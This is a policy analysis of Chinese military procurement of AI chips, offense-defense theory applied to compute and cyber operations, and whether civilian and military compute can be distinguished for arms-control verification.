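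The PLA wants to use commercial models. In August 2025, one unit requested a system that would use a DeepSeek model to translate, answer questions, analyze flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based command system for groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province wanted to connect such models to a cyber range, a closed network for practicing attacks and defense.

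Two committees of the US House of Representatives published similar findings in November 2026. The committees also described the PLA testing several Chinese companies' models on isolated networks for software development and using AI for medical records, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), an agency story that the site edited automatically with AI. If these accounts are right, the PLA's AI depends heavily on civilian companies' compute.

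A PLA research laboratory also requested 16 H100 chips in May 2025 to study radar and infrared signatures with a DeepSeek model and one from Alibaba. Nvidia spokesperson John Rizzo has argued that such amounts are tiny because advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*).

Sixteen H100s are too few for the PLA to train a leading model, but they are useful to a laboratory that starts with a finished one. At 40% utilization, they could fine-tune a model with 70 billion parameters, the size indicated by the DeepSeek model's name, on a billion tokens in about 18 hours.

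Other records show a steady demand for advanced chips but not how many the PLA has:

| Source | What it counted |
|---|---|
| Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* | More than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records, involving 374 companies and institutions |
| The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* (2026), on the same records | 540 requests for specific models between 2019 and 2025, nearly half of them for Nvidia's A100 and A800 |
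| C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) | At least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and mid-January 2026 |

A request for chips may not lead to a delivery, and one request can cover many chips. C4ADS, a Washington research group, thinks the universities' academic status hides ties to the military and intelligence services, but some of the 56 chips may be used for ordinary research. Costello found that military buyers also rent computing from outside companies, so some of the computing they use would never appear as a chip purchase. McFaul and Bresnick say they can't assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips.

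Several official American reports agree that the PLA wants these chips, but they partly rely on the same evidence. According to *Chip Nvidia, l’esercito cinese li cerca per le armi IA* (2026), from the Italian news agency AGI, the Commission's 2026 report says the PLA seeks Nvidia chips because Huawei's and Cambricon's are still behind. The report cites the CSET findings, so it doesn't independently confirm them. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that the Pentagon also found the PLA reliant on American AI chips in 2025.

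UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* reports that the Commission considers the overall gap in computing power significant and attributes it mainly to export controls. But according to SANA, the Commission also described PLA exercises in 2026 that used AI to recognize targets and distribute fire. The PLA has evidently tried out military AI despite a national shortage of compute, although the exercises don't show how well it worked.

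The US military also adapts commercial models. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A year earlier, Hickey noted that Scale AI's Donovan and Palantir's AIP were being tested for battlefield assessment and planning. Khlaaf and colleagues describe a proposal to use images from OpenAI's DALL-E to help Pentagon computers recognize battlefield conditions. Tests and proposals don't prove that a system works in the field, and a contract's value doesn't show how much compute the military uses under it.

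This evidence also tests Hickey's 2024 prediction that military systems would mostly use chips from older manufacturing processes, even after armed forces adopted foundation models. He reasoned that durability, security and reliability often matter more in the field than speed. He made exceptions for processing intelligence data and for military research, which could use some commercial chips.

The H100s and A100s in the Chinese records are advanced chips, so they count against the general prediction, but many of their uses fit his exceptions. The laboratory that requested 16 H100s was doing research, and another unit wanted a server with Nvidia H20s for a simulation. The records also can't show what most Chinese military systems use, because investigators were looking for American AI chips and wouldn't have been interested in a missile's older processor. Many of the documents McFaul and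 Bresnick reviewed also require Chinese technology.

The small computers Ukraine uses on the battlefield support Hickey's view that weapons can work without the fastest chips. But the Jetson Orin isn't an old chip. Samsung makes it with an 8-nanometer process, which is more advanced than the 16-nanometer limit Hickey uses to describe American export controls. Hickey was therefore more accurate about how much computing a weapon needs than about the age of its chip.

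## Whether compute can be called offensive or defensive

Hickey asked whether a state should read a rival's compute as offensive or defensive. Those words can describe a device, a state's military posture or its purpose. A landing craft is an offensive device because it is built to put soldiers on a shore that someone else holds. The Allied forces that gathered in southern England in 1944 had an offensive posture because they were preparing to invade Normandy. Their governments' purpose was to free a country that Germany had conquered, which few people would call aggression.

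A device, the posture it supports and the purpose behind it often differ in whether they are offensive or defensive. An interceptor missile is a defensive device, but an army can use interceptors to protect its own advance. A government that expects an attack may plan to strike first for a reason it sincerely considers defensive.

An AI chip does arithmetic, which is neither offensive nor defensive. It becomes part of a military posture only after someone decides what to build with it and armed forces plan around the result. A government seeking security and one seeking to expand could want the same chips.

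Jervis's test of whether a state would want a weapon if the other side had none works best for things that are useful only in fighting, so it doesn't help much with compute. The United States and China would each want large data centers even if the other had no chips, because both have shops, hospitals and laboratories that use AI.

Knowing that a state used its chips to train a model doesn't show whether the chips are offensive or defensive. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the same pattern-recognition methods can detect an intruder in a computer network or help the intruder avoid detection. They think whether a system favors attack or defense depends on how people develop, deploy and control it, and that one system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another. Their paper is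 about harm to society as a whole, but the same reasoning applies when two states face each other.

The terms "offensive" and "defensive" can still be useful for things that aren't weapons. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) applies them to knowledge by asking how much a given piece of it helps attackers compared with defenders in a given setting. It cites the legal scholar Swire, who argues that publishing a program's code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and programmers who hear about them can fix them. By contrast, an army that published a map of its minefields would mostly help its enemy, because the army has little to learn from outsiders. For compute, the equivalent question would be whom another million chips would help and what they would help them do.

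### The older argument about weapons

Governments faced the same problem with weapons at the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932, where they tried to agree on which weapons were especially offensive so that they could ban or limit them. Committees of experts on land, naval and air forces couldn't produce an agreed list. Countries with large surface fleets tended to call submarines offensive and battleships defensive, and those with smaller navies tended to argue the opposite. The conference broke up in 1934 without a treaty. Self-interest explains some of the disagreement, but a battleship can in fact both protect a convoy and shell a port.

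Scholars have had a similar difficulty with the offense-defense balance. Hickey cites a 1984 critique by the political scientist Jack Levy and lists the objections that claims about the balance are vague, its variables are hard to measure and its predictions are doubtful. The claims are vague partly because "balance" has several meanings. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that people use it to mean the incentive to attack, how much each side spends, how much damage attacks do or how difficult they are. An attack may be cheap and easy but do little harm, so the balance can favor offense in one sense and defense in another.

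Supporters of the theory reply by picking one meaning and defining it. In 1995 Sean Lynn-Jones defined the balance as the ratio between what an attacker must invest to win and what the defender invests. If a state needs $3 million of forces to beat a defender that has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann 1998) uses a similar ratio for taking territory and argues that critics have exaggerated how hard the balance is to measure.

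A cost ratio meets Levy's objection better than it solves the problem at Geneva. It compares all the forces that each side would use, so it can be clear without establishing whether a battleship is offensive. Analysts can therefore stop classifying weapons as offensive or defensive and still ask whether attack or defense is cheaper. Scholars haven't settled how much the answer matters, though. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, still asks whether a meaningful balance exists that substantially affects how likely and severe wars are.

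*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* also expresses doubt that an overall verdict is useful, because the goal is to help defenders whether attack or defense has the advantage. This is good advice for someone choosing which security tools to fund, but a state deciding how to respond to a rival needs to know which has the advantage. If attack is much cheaper than defense, the state may have to outspend its rival just to stay safe.

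### Whether civilian or military comes first

Hickey argues that the terms "offensive" and "defensive" don't apply at every stage of development, not that they are meaningless. He says an observer can ask whether something is civilian or military at every stage, from research through testing to deployment, and he would ask that first. He considers inputs such as compute the hardest part of the process to classify, but also the least threatening militarily.

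The terms "offensive" and "defensive" do apply to some finished systems. In 2009, according to Hickey, Vladimir Putin supported an American deployment of the Aegis missile-defense system in the Black Sea because it would not have been very effective against Russian missiles. Russia could infer from the limits of the hardware that the system was meant for Iran, but it could not have learned this from the chips that engineers used to design Aegis. Hickey expects such inferences to get harder as more general foundation models replace narrower software.

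His order of questions makes sense for a data center. If all the chips at Horinger were running shopping apps, there would be little point in asking whether they were offensive. But the order doesn't always hold, because attackers can use civilian products without first converting them into military systems. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Withers (2025) writes that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have all seen state-sponsored groups from North Korea, Iran and China use products such as ChatGPT and Gemini for research, translation and coding.

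Some civilian products even do what an attacker does. The company XBOW has an automated system for penetration testing, which means breaking into a customer's computers with permission to find weak points. XBOW reported that the system performed much better when it began using OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. Someone without permission could use the same skills to break in and steal data.

Hickey could reply that whether a system is civilian or military depends on the user, so a chatbot becomes military when an army's hackers use it. That preserves his order in principle, but victims often know they have been attacked before they know who did it. A hospital's staff can see that their files are locked, but it may take months to find out whether criminals or a foreign army locked them.

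Even when the user is clearly military, an observer may be unable to tell attack from defense. States break into each other's networks partly to learn what their rivals can do and what they intend, which Withers points out can have defensive value. Since 2018, US Cyber Command has aimed to keep a constant presence inside adversaries' networks so it can disrupt attacks before they start. The adversary can't tell from this presence whether the Americans will only watch, because the same access would let them do damage later.

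### How more compute can change the balance

Compute can help attackers more than defenders without being offensive in itself. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens when both sides invest more. Lynn-Jones's definition of the offense-defense balance assumes that the ratio of spending an attacker needs stays the same, so if $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million, $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this assumption is often wrong.

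One example is a wall along a border. If it covers half the border, the attacker goes around it, so a wall that covers the whole border is far more than twice as useful. France had this problem in 1940. Its Maginot Line fortifications did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German plan exploited the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have done better.

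Garfinkel and Dafoe build a simple model of the same effect in software. Attackers and defenders both search a program for flaws that would let someone break in. A flaw that the attacker finds and the defender doesn't is called a zero day, and it is valuable because nobody has fixed it. Let N be the number of flaws in the program, and let A and D be the attacker's and defender's effort, in units that each find one flaw on average. As long as neither side's effort exceeds N, the attacker can expect to end up with this many zero days:

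A × (N − D) / N

The attacker finds A flaws, and (N − D)/N is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. Once either side's effort reaches N, it has found everything and more effort adds nothing. For a program with 10 flaws, the formula gives:

| Defender's effort | Zero days if the attacker's effort is equal | Zero days if the attacker's effort is double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
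| 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides search little, they rarely find the same flaws, so almost everything the attacker finds is a zero day. If both go from 2 units to 4, the attacker's expected number of zero days rises from 1.6 to 2.4. But if both go from 5 to 10, it falls from 2.5 to zero, because the defender has found every flaw. Equal increases in investment therefore favor attack at first and defense later.

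The ratio of the attacker's input to the defender's also changes. The attacker needs only 2 units to expect one zero day if the defender has put in 5, but needs 10 if the defender has put in 9.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find a similar pattern for ground invasions. An attacker can break through a thin line by concentrating its forces, as the Allies did in Normandy after deceiving Germany about where they would land. If both sides had had far more troops, Germany could have defended every beach where it thought a landing was likely. The extra Allied troops would have helped less, because only so many soldiers can usefully attack in one place.

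The pattern depends on whether the defender can eventually cover every way in, which isn't always possible. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target. If every missile that gets through hits the ship, 10 missiles against 10 interceptors produce 2 hits on average, and 100 against 100 produce 20. The ship can't just fire many more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might do better against a drone swarm, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

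In the model, compute counts as effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better tools for finding flaws as an increase in both sides' investment, and they note that running more copies of a program often costs little. If two rival states both use their data centers to search for flaws, they move down the table together. The same additional chips could help attackers at the top of the table, where investment is low, and defenders at the bottom, where it is high.

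### Cyber operations

Real software is harder to defend than a program with 10 flaws. The model assumes that nobody adds flaws during the search, that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, and that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last. But programmers introduce new flaws with every update, and Withers describes most modern software as so full of flaws that finding and fixing them all is impractical. If a program has 1,000 flaws and each side puts in 100 units of effort, the attacker can expect 90 zero days. If both sides double their effort, the attacker can expect 160. Defenders might have to search much harder before more effort on both sides began to favor them.

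AI could also help defenders by making the two sides' searches for flaws more alike. People search in different ways, but automated tools may tend to notice the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that more overlap favors the defender, because the defender can fix any flaw that both sides find. In the extreme case, if both sides ran the same foundation model in the same way and found exactly the same flaws, the attacker would have no zero days, though it could still exploit a flaw before the defender fixed it.

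The models' hacking skills have improved quickly. On Cybench, a set of challenges in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden data, Anthropic's best score rose from 20% in February 2025 to about 55% in May, according to Withers. In September 2025, he judged that the practical effects were still mostly incremental. Models have become considerably more capable since then, so these scores are better evidence of how quickly models were improving than of what they can do now. The scores also measure only attack skills, so they can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more.

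Withers thinks AI has mostly helped defenders so far, because it can watch a whole network at once and respond to an intruder in seconds, before the damage spreads. But he considers the future advantage "not predetermined". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that work on defensive AI may also speed up attacks, and that the balance between attackers and defenders can shift unpredictably.

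Whether compute helps attackers or defenders depends a lot on who gets a new model first. If the maker of the earlier program with 10 flaws gets early access to a strong model and puts in 8 units of effort, while attackers with older tools manage only 2, the attackers can expect 0.4 zero days. If the attackers get the model first and the effort numbers are reversed, they can expect 6.4. The total effort is the same in both cases, so an estimate of the world's compute would not distinguish them.

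Finding a flaw first also doesn't help defenders unless they fix it. Someone has to write the fix, called a patch, and every user has to install it. Suppose both sides put in 8 units, but a hospital's staff install only half of the patches. The hospital is then only as safe as if the defender had put in 4 units, and attackers can use 4.8 flaws against it instead of 1.6. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organizations that are slow to adopt new technology, similarly objects that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result only helps if companies invest in defense.

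Speed matters during the attack as well. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who try to get past a series of defenses before anyone detects them. In this model, slowing the defender slightly raises the risk of a breach as much as an exponential increase in the number of attacks. A large data center would let an attacker launch many more attacks at once, but by this reasoning it would matter more whether AI made attackers faster than defenders.

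It is hard to predict whether AI will speed up attackers or defenders more. Many steps on both sides are already fast, and attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off an alarm. Defenders can also slow an attack by locking accounts, limiting how fast data can leave the network, or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

The compute needed to search software for flaws could favor attackers. Traditional security software costs almost nothing to run, but many of the best AI models do better when they use more compute to reason, and that compute costs money on every run. Suppose a thorough search of one program costs $10,000. A bank with 1,000 programs would pay $10 million to search them all. An attacker could search ten for $100,000 and would need to find only one flaw that the bank had missed.

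Falling prices only partly solve this. Withers reports that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, so the bank could run the same search a year later for $1 million. But developers keep charging high prices for their newest models, and an attacker with a short list of targets can afford them.

Defenders can share the work of finding software flaws, which attackers working in secret usually can't. If thousands of banks use the same program, its maker can search it for flaws once and send every bank the patch. The attacker's advantage is therefore probably greatest against software that one organization wrote for itself and nobody else checks.

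At the national level, a state's compute stock limits how much it could search for software flaws but is weak evidence of how much it does search. The United States has far more compute than China, but most of it belongs to companies that use it for other things. The country also has a great deal to protect, and Withers calls it an attractive target because it is wealthy and depends heavily on computer networks. A smaller stock that a government devotes to finding flaws in a few power companies' software could be more dangerous to those companies than a much larger one used mostly to select advertisements.

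Compute could also make striking first more tempting, an effect Glaser and Kaufmann treat separately from the cost ratio. Cyberattacks run quickly once they begin, but sophisticated ones can take months of planning and thousands of hours of work. Withers thinks this helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If AI systems could carry out every step, from choosing a target to causing the damage, a state could prepare an attack in time to support an invasion. Officials in the targeted state might have little time to work out what was happening and de-escalate.

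Such attacks could also continue without human instructions. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that sabotaged an Iranian nuclear plant, had to work with little outside contact because the plant's computers were cut off from the internet. Its makers needed years of intelligence about the plant to plan each step in advance. A program that could adapt on its own would need less preparation. It would also send fewer messages to its controllers, and defenders often catch intruders by noticing such messages.

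### A judgment for each domain

An official in Washington therefore can't call the chips at Horinger offensive or defensive, but she can ask what they would change in a particular domain. If China used them to search widely used software for flaws, the chips would probably help Chinese attackers as long as the software's makers had found only a small share of the flaws. If Chinese companies instead used them to find and report flaws in the same software, American users would be safer too.

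Her answer could be quite different for biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attack already has the advantage there and that AI may increase it. One reason, according to Pilz and colleagues, is that even a very capable model for predicting proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker model. In that case the United States couldn't make itself safe just by having more compute than the attacker. In missile defense, compute might improve the aim of each interceptor, but the number of missiles and interceptors would still matter a great deal.

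Her judgment about any of these domains would also apply only to a particular time. If software makers found and fixed most of the flaws in the programs that American power companies use, a Chinese data center searching for the remaining flaws would threaten those companies less than it does today, even with twice as many chips.

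## Telling civilian from military compute

Hickey recommends that officials ask whether a rival's compute is civilian or military before asking whether it favors attack. He takes this approach from research on arms control. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) asked why states have limited some military technologies by treaty but not others, when almost all have civilian uses too. Their answer depends on two properties of the technology.

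One property is civil-military distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell civilian from military use. A battleship has heavy guns and armor that a cargo ship lacks, so a spy can usually work out which one a shipyard is building, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones. The other property is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Aircraft do many jobs for both, while nuclear technology does very few, mainly making bombs and generating electricity.

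### What inspectors need to see

If civilian and military uses look alike, a state can break an agreement without hiding the activity, and its rivals have to inspect more closely to catch it (the detection problem). If the technology is also highly integrated, close inspection reveals too much (the disclosure problem).

Suppose two states agreed to ban armed drones. An inspector checking that a commercial drone factory wasn't arming its drones would also see how it made its batteries and how many unarmed military drones it could build in a war. Her government could pass the battery methods to its own companies and use what she learned about production capacity to choose targets. An inspector at a uranium plant, by contrast, learns a lot about the nuclear program but almost nothing about the army's tanks.

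Coe and Vaynman had already studied this trade-off between transparency and security in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). They think fear of cheating can't fully explain why states rarely limit their arms, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors in. States often refuse because what the inspectors learn could help the other side in a war.

Coe and Vaynman use a model in which one state may arm secretly while another watches. If future benefits count about as much as present ones, a deal without inspections can hold when:

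[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The right side is what the first state expects to gain by cheating. Its secret effort costs k and has probability λ of succeeding in a given period, and success would leave it better off by G than if the deal had collapsed. The left side is what it expects to lose by cheating. S is the total the deal saves the two states, and also the most that one could offer the other for keeping it. The cheating state loses S if its effort succeeds, because the new weapons are then obvious, or if the effort fails and the other state detects it, which happens with probability τ.

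Suppose, using made-up numbers, that k is 1, λ is 10%, G is 50 and S is 10. Cheating is then worth 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. If the watching state has a 20% chance of detecting a failed effort, the expected loss is (0.1 + 0.18) × 10 = 2.8, which is less than 4, so the first state cheats. If the chance is 50%, the expected loss is 5.5 and the deal can hold.

Spies alone might provide a 50% chance of detecting battleships, but they probably couldn't do so for a military project inside a data center that looks like any other. The watching state would need inspections. The deal would then also require that inspectors not learn anything so useful in a war that their government would do better to break the deal and exploit the information.

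Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, according to Coe and Vaynman. They say Iraq had nothing to hide, but its obstruction kept other countries suspicious. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections because it couldn't otherwise be sure Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of that period covered only the construction of battleships and other capital ships, which governments could check through espionage.

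### The record of 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on all 24 technologies that states have made into distinct weapons or weapon platforms in the modern era. They used case studies to rate each one high or low on both properties, then looked at what happened when states tried to negotiate limits. Because some technologies changed category over time, there are 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
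|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range rockets since 1970. States reached agreements on both. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States limited many of them, with no inspections or restricted ones. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. States limited three of them, in the nuclear case with intrusive inspections. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. States reached one agreement, which is hard to verify. |

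Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone" for arms control. The one agreement there, the Biological Weapons Convention, still has no standing system for checking compliance. As an article in the defense magazine War on the Rocks points out, this is partly because of ordinary political disputes over commercial secrets, biodefense and export controls.

Five cases is a small sample, and Vaynman and Volpe themselves rated both the technologies and the outcomes. Some are also weak tests. For example, governments presumably had little interest in a treaty on motor vehicles, no matter how hard it would have been to check.

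The best evidence comes from technologies whose civilian and military versions became easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads, while the missiles were in hardened silos. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit missiles.

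Satellites had also improved by then, which could equally explain the agreement. But Vaynman and Volpe found a 1971 American intelligence estimate that attributed the greater clarity to physical differences between the rockets.

Space technology changed in the opposite direction. By the late 1970s a single spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said the Shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it. In June 1979 the same two governments signed a second missile agreement while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress, so bad relations can't easily explain the difference.

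### Rating compute

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because any sign of what a system is for would be hidden in its code. They didn't rate compute. Their list leaves out the means of producing weapons and anything that is only a component of one, such as a microprocessor. But they divide distinguishability into four attributes that also suit a data center, and this report uses those attributes to rate compute below. A low rating means an observer would struggle to tell civilian from military use.

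A large AI site is easy to see, but its appearance makes it hard to classify as civilian or military. A military site the size of Horinger would need the same cooling towers, substation and generators. The Chinese military laboratory that requested 16 H100s wanted the same product a hospital might buy. Computers built into ships and drones look different because they have to survive heat, shock and jamming, but satellite counts of data centers don't include them.

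Civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart by how they are developed. A company and an army can use the same chips, the same training run and the same general model. Their paths mostly separate at fine-tuning, which can take seconds of a large cluster's time. Civilian and military nuclear programs also overlap for a long time. In 1963 American intelligence analysts considered the early stages of making plutonium for a bomb "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". But turning the plutonium into a bomb requires activities that a power company has no reason to carry out. The equivalent stage for AI is connecting the model to weapons and testing it. This takes place on ships and firing ranges, where it may be visible, but observing it does little to identify which data center did the computing.

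The rating for **doctrine and deployment** is medium for chips that armed forces run themselves and low for those they rent. Doctrine here means how armed forces plan to use a technology, which can create habits that others notice, as when the Soviet Union began putting missiles in silos. Chips on a military base, run by soldiers on a closed network, are fairly easy to classify. China's armed forces use closed networks for some of their AI work, but they also rent computing from outside companies. An observer who classified compute by its location would correctly identify the closed networks but miss the rented computing.

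The longer it takes to convert something to military use, the more time others have to notice. Turning a merchant ship into a warship took substantial work in a shipyard. A data center's owner can move chips from a shopping app to military planning by loading a different model and different data, perhaps within hours. Secret work takes longer to set up because it needs vetted staff and secure connections. An intelligence service might notice these preparations, but once they are complete, the owner could switch between civilian and military work every night.

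Military compute is hard to tell from civilian compute, mainly because military work doesn't require a different machine. Deployment is the one attribute that might make the two easier to distinguish, but it depends on the government's choices. Armed forces can rent computing if they want to hide it, or build their own site if they don't mind being recognized.

### How much an inspection would reveal

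Compute is clearly highly integrated in the civilian economy, but its military integration is less certain. This matters because chemical technology is similar, in that factories everywhere use chemicals but armies have few uses for chemical weapons. Despite the widespread civilian use, states agreed on the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, and chemical companies pressed for limits on its inspections to protect their trade secrets.

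Compute might be in the same position if armed forces used large data centers for only one or two purposes. But China's armed forces want AI for work as different as translation and cyber training, so a single inspection could already reveal something about several unrelated activities. Compute is therefore probably in the dead zone or heading there.

The War on the Rocks article is less certain about this. It places advanced AI clusters "uneasily between the cases" because they are physical installations that need power, networks and cooling, and because their chips come from a concentrated supply chain. These features make clusters easier to monitor than biotechnology, where the dangerous material can be microscopic, but they help an observer find and count chips much more than they help her learn what the chips are doing.

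NIPP (2026), an American think tank, rejects the comparison with weapons altogether. It argues that Washington and Beijing are both wrong to treat AI as something states can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability and the real competition is over inputs such as compute, chip plants and talent. That is a reasonable objection to a treaty limiting "military AI", but states still need to understand a rival's chips. If anything, the argument gives the official in Washington more reason to be interested in them.

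How much an inspection reveals depends partly on where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart suggest that states could agree not to put AI data centers inside sensitive military facilities, so that inspectors could visit them without seeing anything else. They also suggest keeping AI chips apart from other computing, because an inspector who measures a building's total electricity use can't learn much about the AI if other machines there also use a lot of power.

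Placing data centers outside military bases would make inspections safer but leave the purpose of the chips unclear. A data center outside a base could still process data for people inside it over a cable.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes several methods that reveal less than a full inspection. Cameras could show that nobody had removed or tampered with the chips. Inspectors could check a building's design for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear sites. Patterns of electricity use might show whether the chips were developing a model or running one. Inspectors could not learn from these methods who the model was for, since armies and companies both develop and run models.

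Another proposal is to build the checks into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses devices that could limit what ordinary AI chips do, for example by blocking training on dangerous biological data. More speculatively, a device might detect that it was operating a military drone and shut down. This could ease the trade-off, because the rival would learn only that the chips had complied with a rule.

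A device like this would work best where the forbidden activity looks different from permitted activity, as work with some biological data might. It would have more trouble with a request to move 400 trucks across a river, which could come from an army or a construction company. According to the same paper, states may often rely on their intelligence services to find military sites instead, but some risky military uses may not be tied to any easily detected building.

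Nuclear agreements have dealt with similar difficulties. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of their lessons for AI treaties, lists protecting secrets and checking nationwide inventories of dual-use items among the problems the two fields share. States accepted nuclear inspections partly because the inspections revealed so little beyond nuclear activity. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they also saw a benefit, since inspections would show Moscow that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb. By contrast, an American cloud company that opened its data centers to Chinese inspectors would expose the work of thousands of customers in every industry.

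### Hickey's four stages

Vaynman and Volpe give each technology one rating for a given period. Hickey argues that the rating for foundation models changes as they move from development into use, so he rates each stage separately:

| Stage | What an observer looks at | How easily she can tell civilian from military |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data | Low |
| | Algorithms | Very low |
| | Compute | Low to medium |
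| Model capabilities | How general the model is, and how much it knows about sensitive fields | Falls as either increases |
| | Uncertainty about what the model can do | Falls as uncertainty grows |
| System | Hardware | High |
| | Software and the wider information environment | Medium |
| Deployment | How specialized civilian and military versions are | Rises as they become more specialized |
| | How far civilian advances carry over to the military | Falls as more carries over |

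Algorithms rate lowest because their broad principles are widely known and their details are secret. The finished model also fits in files small enough to copy unnoticed. Data rates a little higher. The text used to train a general model reveals little about its owner, but a smaller dataset for fine-tuning can reveal a great deal. Labeled photographs of destroyers, for example, would be hard to explain as data for a civilian product.

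Compute rates highest of the three because outsiders can track it. Hickey points to the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the patterns on advanced chips. When he wrote in 2024, only the Dutch company ASML could make them, and it had few customers. He adds that satellites and sensors could detect the electricity, water and heat involved in training a leading model.

These are good reasons to think an observer can find compute and perhaps tell that it is training a model, but not that she can tell whether the model is for an army. Hickey treats that as a separate and harder question. His main evidence on it was that armed forces would want durable chips from older manufacturing processes, and the Chinese requests for H100s and A100s have weakened that evidence. Without it, "low" seems more accurate for compute than "low to medium", at least in large data centers.

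Hickey considers inputs the hardest stage to classify, because they are useful for almost everything, and the least threatening, because a state still has to turn them into a working system. Their purpose may become clearer during development, as the purpose of the Aegis missile-defense system did to Russia.

Hickey's claim that inputs are the hardest stage to classify as civilian or military is weaker now than it was in 2024. By Hickey's reasoning, a model becomes harder to classify as it becomes more general. A model that can translate, write software and interpret photographs is about as ambiguous as the chips it runs on, and a foreign observer may never get to examine it. Compute is still harder to classify than military hardware, but it may now be no harder to classify than the finished model.

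Whether inputs are still the least threatening depends on what else the state has. If it has no good model and no way to get one, its chips are as far from military use as Hickey suggests. If it already has one, the chips are more than an input to something it might build later. It can use them to run more copies of the model or let it reason for longer, and the result could be useful to its armed forces the same day.

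Hickey also describes a conversion rate between civilian and military progress. If civilian capabilities improve by x percent and military ones improve by y percent as a result, the rate is y/x, and a value near 1 means the two are closely tied and hard to tell apart. He thought the rate was low in 2024 because models weren't reliable enough for most military work.

Nobody has measured how much of an improvement in civilian models carries over to military use, and the rate probably varies a great deal between tasks. A better civilian model for finding software flaws is immediately a better military one, so the rate for that task must be close to 1. For guiding a missile, it may still be near zero, because the military version also needs new hardware and years of testing. Hickey would rather see states limit weapons platforms than models, since they can recognize hardware most easily.

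### What could take the place of enrichment

Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but observers have some physical clues. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to no more than about 5%, while a bomb maker wants about 90%. If a country says it needs fuel for its power stations but enriches far beyond 5%, other states have reason to question that claim.

The type of reactor is also informative. Operators normally have to shut down a light-water reactor to change its fuel, which outsiders can notice. They can refuel some heavy-water reactors without a shutdown, which makes it easier to remove the fuel early, when its plutonium is best for weapons.

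These clues are imperfect because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material. They still help because a bomb maker needs something that a power company has almost no use for. A comparable clue for compute would have to be something that military users need, civilian users rarely want, and outsiders can see.

Chip type doesn't distinguish military from civilian compute, because both kinds of user want the fastest chips they can get. Domestic chips, which many Chinese military requests specify, aren't a distinctive sign either, since Horinger uses Huawei's chips and probably serves a wide range of customers.

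The network layout inside a data center can show what kind of work its owner expects. Training one large model requires very fast connections among thousands of chips, whereas inference, which means answering separate questions from many users, has lower networking demands. An observer who got inside and saw the cabling could make a good guess about whether the data center was meant for training or inference, but the cabling would look the same whether the model was for military or civilian use.

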